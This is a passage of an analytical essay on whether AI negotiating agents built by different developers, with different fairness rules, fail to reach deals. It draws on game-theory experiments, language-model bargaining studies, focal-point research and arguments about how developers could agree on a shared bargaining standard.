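| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pairing scored 0.12, almost wiping out the gains, while the reverse pairing scored 0.92, probably because the two roles are unequal. If the player who profits less is inequity-averse, it takes an occasional Disagreement coin as its fair share, and a utilitarian counterpart treats this as betrayal and punishes it. With the welfare functions swapped, the player who profits less never claims the extra coin, so its counterpart has nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues confirm that amTFT agents in this game punished some moves meant to serve an impartial welfare function. A company could therefore test its agent against a rival's in one role, find no problem, and still see talks collapse when the roles are reversed.

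Agents with the same welfare function also fell short of a perfect score, with 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequity-averse. Some of this shortfall may come from imperfect training, but it also fits Clifton's warning that agents can share a welfare function and still settle on incompatible ways to maximise it. False accusations of betrayal are another possible cause. The researchers had to simplify the test for betrayal because an earlier version, which simulated many steps ahead, was so noisy that it flagged honest play. A standard that specified only the welfare function would not remove these losses.

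The LOLA results suggest that developers may not avoid the problem by declining to take a position on fairness. In the joint venture game, separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes that no designer had chosen, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. This is weaker evidence of disagreement about fairness, though, because the researchers expect unmodified LOLA agents to fail in the symmetric version of the game too, where every impartial rule recommends the same coin toss. Separate training also doesn't always produce conflicting conventions. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and pairing agents with different labels did little extra harm.

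The damage can also be permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a class of repeated games, two agents that are each optimal with partners of their own kind can punish each other indefinitely. In the joint venture, the first company's agent can do the most harm by choosing B, which limits the second company to 1 million. The second company's agent can do the most harm by choosing S, which limits the first to 2 million. Each agent therefore punishes with the plan it also considers fair, and once the punishment starts, both companies get nothing every month.

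### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues then introduced a more flexible version of the method, *amTFT(W)*, which gives an agent a set, W, of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one function and draws again from the set if its counterpart seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if it detects a real betrayal.

In the joint venture game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent did. The method resembles Rosenschein and Genesereth's lists of acceptable deals, but lists principles instead of outcomes. It also suggests that developers might not have to give up their preferred rules if each also accepted one rule that all the others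 accept. However, a flexible agent can end up following whatever rule an inflexible agent uses.

These experiments show only that if developers build agents around different welfare functions, and the agents cannot adapt, they may waste most of what they could have gained. In the amTFT experiments, the researchers assigned the different welfare functions themselves and discarded utilitarian training runs that reached the egalitarian outcome. The agents were also small networks that could not talk, and the amTFT agents knew each other's rewards exactly. Language models can explain themselves and make counteroffers, so they have ways out of a deadlock that these agents lacked.

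### Language models from different developers

A comparable test of language models would pair models from different developers on bargaining problems where respectable rules give different splits. It would hold skill constant and check whether mixed pairs fail more often than matched ones. The 2025 and 2026 studies each do part of this.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knows the demand for a product bargains with a seller who does not, and they try to agree on a quantity and a payment. The prompts gave the models the payoff formulas and the cost of delay but did not tell them what to offer. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the split depended on who had built them:

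| Developer | Average buyer's share | Average seller's share | Range of buyer's share across the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 60% | 38–42% |
| Google | 50% | 50% | 44–54% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 30% | 53–91% |

If the agents insisted on these shares when they met another developer's model, an Alibaba buyer and an OpenAI seller would together demand 130% of the gains, while an OpenAI buyer and an Alibaba seller would together claim only 70%. Alder's and Birch's mismatched rules also led them to claim too much in some cases and too little in others.

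Across the whole study, which included pairings of different developers' flagship models, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement. Differences between the models affected how they divided the gains. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two developers' models moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Google's flagship took 67% of the gains when it bought from other developers' models and 48% when it sold to them, while Alibaba's kept only 27% as a seller. In effect, these models behaved more like amTFT(W) agents than amTFT(w) agents, because each would accept several splits.

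The different shares probably don't reflect different ideas of fairness either. Because the parties can pay each other, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all divide a known profit equally, regardless of who is the buyer. The shares look more like habits attached to a role. The prompts also specified how patient each side was, and this accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design produced. Standard bargaining theory predicts this response to patience from self-interested parties.

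Disagreement might reduce the gains from a deal by delaying it. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and if waiting shrinks the gains, this used up 21–34% of what was available. But Liang and Xu treat that assumption as a stress test, and the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest while creating more value, so at least some of the extra rounds probably went into finding a better contract.

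Failed deals are easier to find in other studies. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports on models that each bargained with five opponents in cases where both sides could gain from a trade. As a seller, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded little and captured 72.6% of the gains, but it completed only 91.7% of its possible sales, the lowest rate of any seller. As a buyer it completed 96.7%. OpenAI's o3 achieved both a large share and a high deal rate by opening high and then conceding enough to close. Conceding little can therefore lose trades, but those losses don't have to involve a dispute about fairness. When each side hides its limit, a seller can lose a good deal by overestimating what the buyer will pay.

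Older models reached agreement less often. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) describes negotiations in which OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models haggled over cameras, drones and other goods in nine kinds of market. On average, between 69.6% and 88.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on which model was the buyer.

The same study gives reason to think that these failures may come from erratic bargaining, with no stable principle on either side, rather than from rival ideas of fairness. When the seller's opening price for a camera fell from $550 to $520, the average price that Gemini-1.5-Pro paid fell from about $445 to $432, and it fell to about $423 when the buyer made the first offer. In another negotiation, a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480. The agreement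 rate was much higher in the study by Liang and Xu, which included newer models such as GPT-5.2 but used a different task.

### The model or the instructions

A standard among developers makes most sense if the model determines how an agent bargains. If users' instructions matter more, two agents built to the same standard could still disagree because their users gave them different instructions.

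The MIT negotiation competition shows that instructions can have this effect. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each bargained with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job offer, producing about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu give a later total of 182,812.

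The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth. Warm agents reached agreement more often but claimed less of the value when they did, while dominant agents claimed more. Users can therefore change how likely agents on the same model are to reach an impasse by prompting them differently. The competition provides little evidence about rival developers' agents, since it involved only one model, and warmth is a way of bargaining and doesn't determine what split an agent considers fair.

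Anthropic's experiments suggest that the model matters more. In *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, briefly interviewed each employee, and then the agents traded without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose deals the employees honoured, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one, the seller's agent asked for $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Two copies of one model may well think of the same compromise, so this is weak evidence about how agents from different companies would fare.

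Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Opus agents sold the same item for $3.64 more than Haiku agents on average, when the median price was $12, and completed about two more deals per person. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining gained no statistically significant advantage once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices.

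These results show unequal bargaining skill rather than disagreement about fairness. A Haiku agent that accepts a low price has bargained less well, but it doesn't have a different idea of what is fair. Employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. A shared bargaining solution might still help, because a weaker agent would lose less if both sides applied a formula instead of haggling. But that would be an argument for protecting weaker parties, and it would apply even if agents always agreed.

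Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes closer to varying the agents' ideas of fairness. Employees in six offices (201 people, according to the French technology site Clubic) each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book.

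Clubic reports that the cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a book that ranked lower on their list. Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while Opus agents scored 0.12 higher than Haiku agents. The instructions did give agents different aims, since wanting everyone to get a book is a simple social goal. But these figures compare the average gains of each type, so they don't show whether a ruthless agent and a cooperative one failed to trade more often than two agents of the same type. Every agent was again a version of Claude.

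In the book experiment, Anthropic also found that the agents' rankings of ten books matched the employees' own rankings on 61% of pairs, when guessing would match 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their users, and less to how they traded. Any bargaining solution applied to such estimates would divide gains that the agents had measured badly.

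Differences in setup could explain the seemingly conflicting results of the competition and Anthropic's experiments. The competitors had prizes to win and could test and refine their prompts, while Anthropic's employees gave brief instructions in a friendly market. Companies with money at stake will probably behave more like the competitors. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can instruct its agent to act more patient than the firm is, and that the agent's patience affected the split more than anything else they varied. A developer's commitment to a standard would therefore need to limit what users can tell their agents to do.

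### Would similar training data be enough?

Developers may not need to agree in advance, because language models learn from much the same body of human writing and might pick up the same norms from it. The high agreement rates among recent models fit this view, and so does the ease with which two agents split the difference over a bike.

Human writing contains more than one norm of fairness, however. Torges points to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Stastny and colleagues cite a well-known set that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in 15 small-scale societies, where the usual offers varied widely between societies. This is only an analogy, because those societies had separate histories, whereas competing models are trained on many of the same texts. The experiments show that models have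 several human norms to learn from, but not that two models will learn different ones. The gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models is more direct evidence that similar data can produce different bargaining habits, even if those habits don't amount to principles.

Developers' work after this initial training could widen the gap. NDTV Profit, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has sought advice from law firms on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The company wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. If several developers do this work separately, they could arrive at carefully reasoned norms that are incompatible with each other.

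Whether disagreement about fair splits would lead to failed deals depends on how firmly the agents hold their norms. In the language-model studies, agents could usually keep negotiating and make concessions, and most did. Agents that refuse unfair offers on principle, as Torges expects some to do, would be closer to the agents that scored 0.12, especially in disputes where they must commit quickly or have no money to even out the result.

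## Whether a focal point could replace an agreement

Separately built agents would not need a standard if one split stood out so clearly that each agent expected the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling described such outcomes, which he called *focal points*, in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) retells the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each looks for a place that the other will also find obvious, such as the lost-and-found desk. The desk's only advantage is that each expects the other to go there.

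*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they choose the same one. Random choices would match once in 100 attempts on average, but people match much more often because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

Schelling thought that focal points would also work when interests conflict, writing that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." If the wife would rather meet in the travel section and the husband in the sports section, both should still go to the lost-and-found desk, because missing each other is worse than having to walk there.

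Developers might not need an agreement if their agents could find the obvious split by themselves. If the agents couldn't, a standards body might only have to publish a solution, because publication would make that solution the obvious one even if no developer had promised to use it.

### Where an obvious split exists

Agents are most likely to find an obvious split in a symmetric game, such as a choice between plans that pay two companies 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. Every impartial rule recommends a fair coin toss there, though the agents need to see the same coin. The toss stands out because it is the only lottery between the plans that stays the same when the companies swap places. An equal division of money between identical companies stands out for the same reason. Aharon and colleagues describe the general case, in which players with different ideas of what stands out can still converge if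 exactly one option has no interchangeable counterpart.

The joint venture offers no such help, because swapping the companies would turn plan B into a plan paying 1 and 4, and no such plan exists. Plan S stands out for its equal payoffs and plan B for its larger total. The coin toss stands out only to an agent thinking about the product of the payoffs.

A focal point can also be wasteful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Slot 3 is a natural fallback because it is the only one worth the same to both. But moving from slot 3 to either of the others would give one principal 2 more without making the other worse off.

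### Equal shares of what?

People often treat an equal split as the obvious one, but they can disagree about what should be equal. Alvin Roth and his colleagues showed this in experiments where two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, which could differ from the other player's. If they failed to agree, neither won anything.

The tickets make utility measurable because a player either wins the prize or doesn't. Expected utility therefore rises in proportion to the chance of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize changes only the scale of that player's utility. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't depend on that scale, so both give each player 50 tickets, however unequal the prizes are.

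*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews the earlier experiments in the series. In the first, from 1979, players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets about equally. When both players knew that their prizes were unequal, they tended to give more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings closer together.

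In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) then studied pairs in which one player could win $20 and the other $5. To separate the effects of information, they varied which players knew both prizes and whether this was *common knowledge*, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on. When the $5 player did not know about the $20 prize, pairs tended to settle near 50 tickets each. When that player did know, agreements clustered around either 50 tickets each, which equalised the chances of winning, or 20 for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player, which equalised expected winnings at $4.

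A small change to the rules would add another candidate. Suppose the player with the $20 prize could hold at most 60 tickets, a limit like the one on Alder's use of the laboratory instrument. Three kinds of equality would then give three different splits:

| What the players equalise | Tickets for the $20 player | Tickets for the $5 player | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, measured by the chance of winning | 50 | 50 | $10.00 and $2.50 |
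| Share of each player's maximum possible gain | 37.5 | 62.5 | $7.50 and $3.13 |
| Expected money | 20 | 80 | $4.00 and $4.00 |

The experiments suggest that learning more about each other can make agreement harder. Two agents that know nothing about each other's stakes may both consider an equal division of the tickets obvious. If one learns that the other has four times as much to win, it can reasonably argue for a different division. Roth and Murnighan also found more disagreements when the players could not be sure what each other knew.

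### How little conflict it takes

Schelling expected people to follow a salient label even when it favoured one of them. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this by asking people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player had to choose between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building, and both would earn money if they chose the same one. When the payoffs were equal, 90% of 60 participants chose the Sears Tower, so two participants picked at random would match 82% of the time. When one player would get $100 and the other $101, with the building determining who got more, only 60% of 99 participants chose the tower. If players in both roles chose it at that rate, they would match 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

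The same thing happened when the researchers paid participants to choose between the labels X and Y. When each player could earn $5, 76% chose X. When one could earn $5 and the other $6, 33% of participants in one role chose X, compared with 61% in the other.

Hypothetical questions and small payments might not give people enough reason to think about coordinating, so Parravano and Poulsen varied the stakes in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (2015). In their experiment, 288 students each chose once between A and B for about £0.50, £5 or £15. Larger stakes helped students coordinate when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when the two students in a pair preferred different letters, even with payoffs of £15 and £18. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs lead people to ask what is best for themselves instead of what would work for the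 pair.

Rojo Arjona and colleagues tried making the label more conspicuous. Their 210 participants saw a pie with one red slice and between one and ten white slices, and each tried to choose the same slice as a partner. The red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. This helped players match a little more often even when their interests conflicted, with payoffs ranging from 10.1 for one player and 10 for the other to 15 and 6. The table shows how often two randomly chosen players would match in each experiment.

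| Experiment | Equal payoffs | Conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues, X or Y | 64% | 46% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, about £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, about £5 | 72% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, about £15 | 96% | 50% |
| Rojo Arjona and colleagues, 2 slices | 58% | 49–50% |
| Rojo Arjona and colleagues, 11 slices | 85% | 57–61% |

Players may also be drawn to different options when one is more equal and another is more efficient. In another version of the pie game, the red slice paid the two players 18 and 12, and one white slice paid them 10 and 11. Both players would earn more from the red slice, but when the pie had seven slices, 29% of participants chose the white one with the more equal payoffs, and the matching rate was 50%. The researchers call this weak coordination puzzling and suggest that the smaller gap between the payoffs may have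 attracted people.

Other experiments give Schelling's idea more support. Rojo Arjona and colleagues cite earlier work in which players claimed valuable discs from a table and earned money if they did not claim the same ones. Conflicting interests reduced coordination there too, but less than in the study by Crawford and colleagues. In a second pie experiment, 98 participants saw all four kinds of pie instead of one. When interests conflicted, they chose the red slice 66–87% of the time, compared with 53–78% in the first experiment, even though they received no feedback. The researchers think that participants recognised the red slice as a useful cue in the easier pies and then used it in the others. Agents might likewise learn a convention in easy cases and apply it in harder ones, provided they learn the same convention.

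### What stands out to language models

Language models might coordinate on a focal point better than people do, since different models learn from much the same text. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question listed several options, such as five times of the week, and a player scored by choosing the same option as a partner. The payoffs were equal, so the test measures only whether models find the same options obvious.

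The models often matched or outperformed people, though people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions when the instructions called for coordination. The researchers measured success with an index on which random choice scores 1. On the Amsterdam questions, Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 with one another, Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92, and people scored 1.85. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better because their answers varied less. Developers' agents will often meet agents from other families, so they may coordinate less well.

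Models and people can reason very differently about the same question. Given a choice of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly coordinated on Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first, and when told to choose the most distinctive one, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. People asked to guess a partner's choice among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Both choices can be justified, but partners who choose differently still fail to coordinate.

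More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two agents that each pick the first item on their own list will agree only by luck. Most of these results come from open-weight models that are weaker than the systems companies can now deploy, so newer agents may share more conventions. But since more reasoning did not help these models, smarter agents may not find the same focal point either.

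Models coped with some conflict of interest when the game supplied a strong cue. In the Bargaining Table game, two players see discs of different values on a board and assign each disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, each player loses 20% of it. Giving every disc to the nearer player is an obvious rule, and GPT-oss-120B behaved much like an agent that followed it. When it played against recorded human choices, it and the human players jointly earned about 61 points over ten games, compared with 51 for pairs of people. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42.

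In the Bargaining Table game, the positions of the discs suggest a division that the payoffs alone do not. A contract over price and delivery may have nothing like distance to suggest one. The model's partners were also people, so the result doesn't show whether agents from two developers would follow the same cue.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a comparison of models from several providers, includes a game in which two players receive 10 and 7 if both choose A, 7 and 10 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A second version swaps the payoffs to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the larger payoff. Across a wider set of games, cooperation varied between providers and between generations of models, so developers have little reason to rely on conventions their agents happen to have learned.

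### Publishing a rule

If agents don't share a focal point, a standards body could try to create one. Schelling allowed for focal points that come from communication or precedent, and a well-known published rule might work similarly. Suppose a standards body recommends plan S for the joint venture. The first company prefers plan B, but its agent might choose S if it expected the second company's agent to choose it too.

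If q is the probability that the second agent chooses S, the first company can expect 2q million from S and 4(1 − q) million from B, so S is better for it only if q is above two-thirds. The second company prefers S, so its agent would choose it if the first agent was more than one-third likely to do the same. If the body recommended B instead, the thresholds would swap. Either way, the company that likes the recommendation less needs more assurance that the other will follow it.

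Publication alone may not provide that assurance. The second agent must know the rule, expect the first agent to follow it, and expect the first agent to expect the same of it. A developer may read the standard and approve of it, but still train its agent to do something else. In the pie experiment, making the red slice much more conspicuous raised the matching rate under conflict by about ten percentage points. If publishing a rule only made one solution more conspicuous, it might improve coordination by a similarly modest amount.

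A standard could do more than red paint to coordinate agents, because developers can train agents to follow it. Aharon and colleagues' experiments with prompts offer some support, since they show that a single shared sentence can create a convention among models from different developers. When the researchers told every model to choose as a person from Nottingham would, different models coordinated much better with one another, and better than people did. On the question about times of the week, the score rose to 4.74 out of 5 because nearly all the models chose Saturday night.

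Another shared instruction had little effect, even though it was more explicit. It defined four properties that can make an option stand out and ranked them in order of priority: uniqueness, extremeness, centrality, and being the only option without some property. The models still had to decide which option was extreme or central. An instruction to "divide the gains fairly" would leave even more to interpretation, so a published bargaining rule would have to specify what to measure and how.

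These experiments also differ from publication in a more basic way, because the researchers put the same instruction in every model's prompt. A standards body that only publishes a document doesn't control what developers tell their agents. Once developers credibly promise to put the same rule into their agents, they have made the agreement that publication was supposed to replace.

A published rule can make coordination worse if agents already had a better focal point. In one of the pie games, both players earned 10 from the red slice and 11 from one of the white slices, so their interests did not conflict. With two slices, 96% chose the better one and the matching rate was 93%. With eleven slices, 27% of participants chose the red slice and the matching rate fell to 59%. Companies that already split profits equally could similarly fail to coordinate if some agents switched to a newly published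 formula and others did not.

The problem is clearer when one body publishes Nash's rule and another publishes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose Alder and Birch have to divide 100 hours on their instrument. Alder's agent follows Nash's rule and claims 50 hours, while Birch's agent follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and claims 62.5. Both agents are following a published standard, but their claims add up to 112.5 hours. Each company also does better under the rule its agent uses, so neither has much reason to find the other rule more obvious. Aharon and colleagues point out more generally that there may not be a unique focal point if a different equilibrium stands out to each player.

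### Talking before choosing

Most of these experiments prevented players from communicating. Agents that can exchange messages might agree on a plan whether or not it stands out. That works well when neither party prefers one plan to another. If both plans in the joint venture paid 3 million to each company, one agent could announce "plan B", and the other would have no reason to doubt it or refuse.

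In the actual joint venture, the first agent can announce B and the second can announce S. Economists call messages that bind nobody and do not directly affect payoffs *cheap talk*, and Torges notes that cheap talk solves coordination problems much more easily when the parties do not favour different outcomes. An agent that announces its favourite plan is also making a demand, which the other agent has reason to resist.

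Even agents that can read each other's code can fail in this way. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' Scheduling Game, each principal may think the other's agent will probably yield to an agent that always insists on its own slot. Both principals then send agents that always insist, and no meeting takes place. Each principal chose the best agent given its belief, but the two beliefs cannot both be right.

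Renegotiation helps, but only up to a point. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that check whether their first choices would fail and, if so, try to renegotiate. Under fairly mild assumptions about beliefs, each principal would want a program willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff the principal gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game that payoff is 1, the same as each gets from slot 3. Renegotiation cannot guarantee more, because a principal may still believe that holding out will win its favourite slot. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be worth 2 to each, but the agents would have to agree to it.

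Roth and Murnighan's participants could talk more freely, sending each other numerical proposals and any text message that did not reveal who they were. Some pairs still failed to agree, and the agreements that others reached clustered around two ideas of equality. Talking let players argue for the idea that suited them, but it did not make either one obvious to everyone.

Still, agents that can talk to each other probably don't need a standard for everyday trade. The agents in Liang and Xu's study nearly always reached a deal without one. Agents that must commit before they can talk, or that will not concede, would need a common rule before they meet and good evidence that the other side will follow it.

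## How developers could settle on one solution

Developers have to choose a rule before they can commit to it, and every candidate suits some of them better than others. In the laboratory instrument example, Alder does best under the utilitarian rule and Birch under the egalitarian one. If the two companies' developers negotiate over the rule, they face the same problem as their agents, except that they are bargaining over rules instead of hours. They could look for a fair method of choosing rules, but each method would also favour somebody. Torges describes this regress as "incompatibility problems all the way down" and uses it to argue against leaving the choice to future AI systems, but it applies to their developers too.

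People do argue for whichever principle of equality favors them. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls a negotiation between his company and one 2,000 times its size, which could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together would save $5 million. The larger company wanted $4 million of that, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up $4 million, and both sides would then make about the same sacrifice. Both sides thus had a respectable principle for claiming 80%. The larger company eventually bought the smaller one.

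Nalebuff also shows that parties who accept Nash's axioms can still disagree about the solution. The axioms normally apply to gains over the fallback, but a party could apply them to sacrifices, measured down from the best each side could hope for. On the instrument, the best each side could hope for is 60 and 50 respectively, and applying the axioms to sacrifices selects the midpoint of the Pareto frontier, (30, 35), instead of (50, 25).

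How far apart the developers' proposed outcomes can be depends on which rules are on the shortlist. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, scales each party's possible gains from 0 to 1 and finds the greatest distance between two rules' outcomes across all convex two-party problems. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are never more than 0.372 apart. In the worst case, Nash's rule gives one party 1 and the other half, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each two-thirds. The utilitarian outcome can be 0.707 away from either, because it can give one party nearly everything when the other two rules give each party about half. Dropping the utilitarian rule would therefore roughly halve the greatest possible distance between outcomes.

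The *continuous Raiffa solution* is a compromise between the remaining two. It builds up a deal in tiny steps and divides each step in proportion to what each party could still gain. Its outcome is never more than 0.206 from Nash's or 0.192 from Kalai–Smorodinsky's, and on the instrument it gives about (44.6, 27.7). But Steinerberger finds another rule that lies almost directly between the two and much closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky, so developers who wanted a compromise would have to choose which one to use.

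### The argument from ignorance

Torges thinks developers can escape the regress because they know less than their future agents will. They are unsure what they will come to value, which solution they will prefer, and what any agreement would bring them. This uncertainty evens out the expected value of the different rules, while the value of avoiding conflict remains clear. Choosing a rule then becomes closer to a pure coordination problem, which people can usually solve by talking.

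Suppose two developers know that their agents will share instruments like the one Alder and Birch share, but each has an even chance of being in Alder's position or Birch's. Their prospects are then the same as if Alder and Birch swapped roles every month. Both developers expect to do best under the utilitarian rule, then Nash's, then Kalai–Smorodinsky, and worst under the egalitarian rule. Because they rank the rules identically, they have no reason to disagree about which one to adopt.

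Their ignorance doesn't have to be complete, either. On this frontier, a developer ranks the rules in that order if it expects to be in Alder's position more than a third of the time, and in the opposite order if it expects to be there less often. If the two developers' agents meet only each other, and the developers agree on how often each will be in Alder's position, they rank the rules differently only when one of them expects to be there more than two-thirds of the time.

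Torges's argument also depends on the benefit of agreement being large compared with the differences between rules. This is plausible for the disputes he has in mind, where failure could mean something like a nuclear war, but less so for everyday commerce, where recent language models nearly always reach a deal without a shared standard.

He adds that human negotiators tend to be loss-averse and fairly insensitive to the size of very large stakes. Both tendencies should make them care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of an enormous gain. But loss aversion could also work against a standard, because a developer whose agents already win good terms might see a neutral rule as a loss.

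### What equally ignorant developers would choose

Even if no developer can tell which side it will be on, developers may differ in how they choose under ignorance. Harsanyi and John Rawls reached different conclusions about such choices. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone affected would want the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. He denied that they should assign probabilities to the different places, and argued that they would protect the worst-off position.

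Suppose the instrument's gains are in a unit that both developers accept. The four rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Better position | Worse position | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Nash | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 1,250 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 37.5 | 31.25 | 34.4 | 1,172 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 |

A developer that reasons like Harsanyi chooses the utilitarian rule, and one that reasons like Rawls chooses the egalitarian rule. A developer that values every doubling of its gain equally would choose Nash's rule, because its expected utility is highest when the product of the developers' gains is highest. If developers don't know which position they will hold, they have no conflict over who gets which one, but they can still disagree about how much risk to take.

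Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* gives a reason to choose Nash's rule that does not depend on attitudes to risk. It uses the *Suppes–Sen principle*, which rejects an outcome if another would leave both parties better off, either as it stands or with their gains swapped. A developer that doesn't know which side it will be on should find this reasonable. On the instrument's original scale, the principle rejects none of the four rules. But if Birch's units are arbitrary, a rule should satisfy the principle on every scale.

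Multiplying Birch's utilities by 1.55 turns the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome into (37.5, 48.4) and the Nash outcome into (50, 38.75). The higher of the two utilities is now greater under Nash's rule (50 instead of 48.4), and so is the lower (38.75 instead of 37.5). Mariotti proves that only the Nash solution is never beaten in this way, whatever scale is used. A developer who thinks the original units are meaningful can object to the rescaling.

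In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young, whom Torges quotes, described a different kind of ignorance from that of Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers, who do not know which position they will occupy. Young's negotiators may know their positions but not what deals are available. According to Young, negotiators who know the Pareto frontier turn straight to tactics for reaching the point on it that suits them best. Those who don't know it have to explore together what is possible. They may overlook some gains, but they are less likely to end up in a long stalemate.

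Developers know the formulas exactly but not the bargains their agents will face, so they may be ignorant in both ways. Unlike Rawls's choosers, they can find out more. A developer could run thousands of simulated negotiations, discover which rule suits its customers, and argue for that rule on principle. Its rivals would have trouble telling this from a sincere argument. Liang and Xu's results already show which developers' models do better as buyers and which as sellers, so developers probably now have less of the ignorance that Torges relied on in 2021.

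### Developers who can guess where they will stand

Consider a developer whose customers are mostly sellers, and suppose sellers are usually in Birch's position. If the developer expects to be there 80% of the time, and its only rival expects the reverse, their expected gains are:

| Rule | Sellers' developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 28 | 52 |
| Nash | 30 | 45 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 32.5 | 36.3 |
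| Egalitarian | 33.3 | 33.3 |

As in Bach or Stravinsky, the two developers now rank the rules in opposite orders, but both prefer any of the rules to having their agents fail. They could still agree, because moving from the egalitarian to the utilitarian rule gains the rival 18.7 and loses the sellers' developer only 5.3. The rival could offer a concession on another issue and still gain overall. Torges notes that standards bodies can help by having parties negotiate several issues together, so that they can trade one against another.

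In ordinary trade for money, three of the four rules give the same result, so the same developer would care less about which rule the standard uses than about how it measures a seller's fallback. Negotiating that measure could be just as hard as negotiating the rule, and harder for outsiders to follow.

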